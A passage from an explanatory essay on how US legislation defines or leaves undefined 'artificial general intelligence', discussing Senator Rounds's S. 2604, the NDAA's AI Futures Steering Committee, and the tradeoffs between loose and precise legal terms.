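The everyday meaning of a word used in a statute may also change. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A written definition protects a law from this change, though the public may still be confused. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

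### When a loose word is good enough

Congress has enacted one provision that mentions AGI, and it does not define the term. Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. It defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That December, Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA (2025), the annual defence act, provided for a very similar committee but named it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and omitted the definition of AGI.

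The committee has to forecast technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what America's adversaries are doing and work out how commanders could override advanced systems, all of which it can do without a definition of AGI. Members may agree that the Pentagon must be able to switch AGI off even if they disagree about whether it requires a body. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, lists the committee among its policy successes and argues that preparing for future risks requires planning now.

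The best argument for a loose shared term is that people preparing for something unfamiliar don't know which of its properties will matter, so a precise list could lead them to overlook one. The act also covers any system more advanced than those that exist, including systems that only "approach" AGI, so the committee doesn't have to wait for someone to announce that AGI has arrived.

A vague definition can also help people who want to delay safeguards. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. Vagueness is a smaller problem for the Pentagon committee because its main product is a report, due by 31 January 2027. If its members misjudge what AGI will be, they will study some of the wrong things, but others can correct their mistakes. Vagueness is a bigger problem where a company could be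 dissolved or an engineer imprisoned for 20 years, because they need to know beforehand which systems the law forbids.
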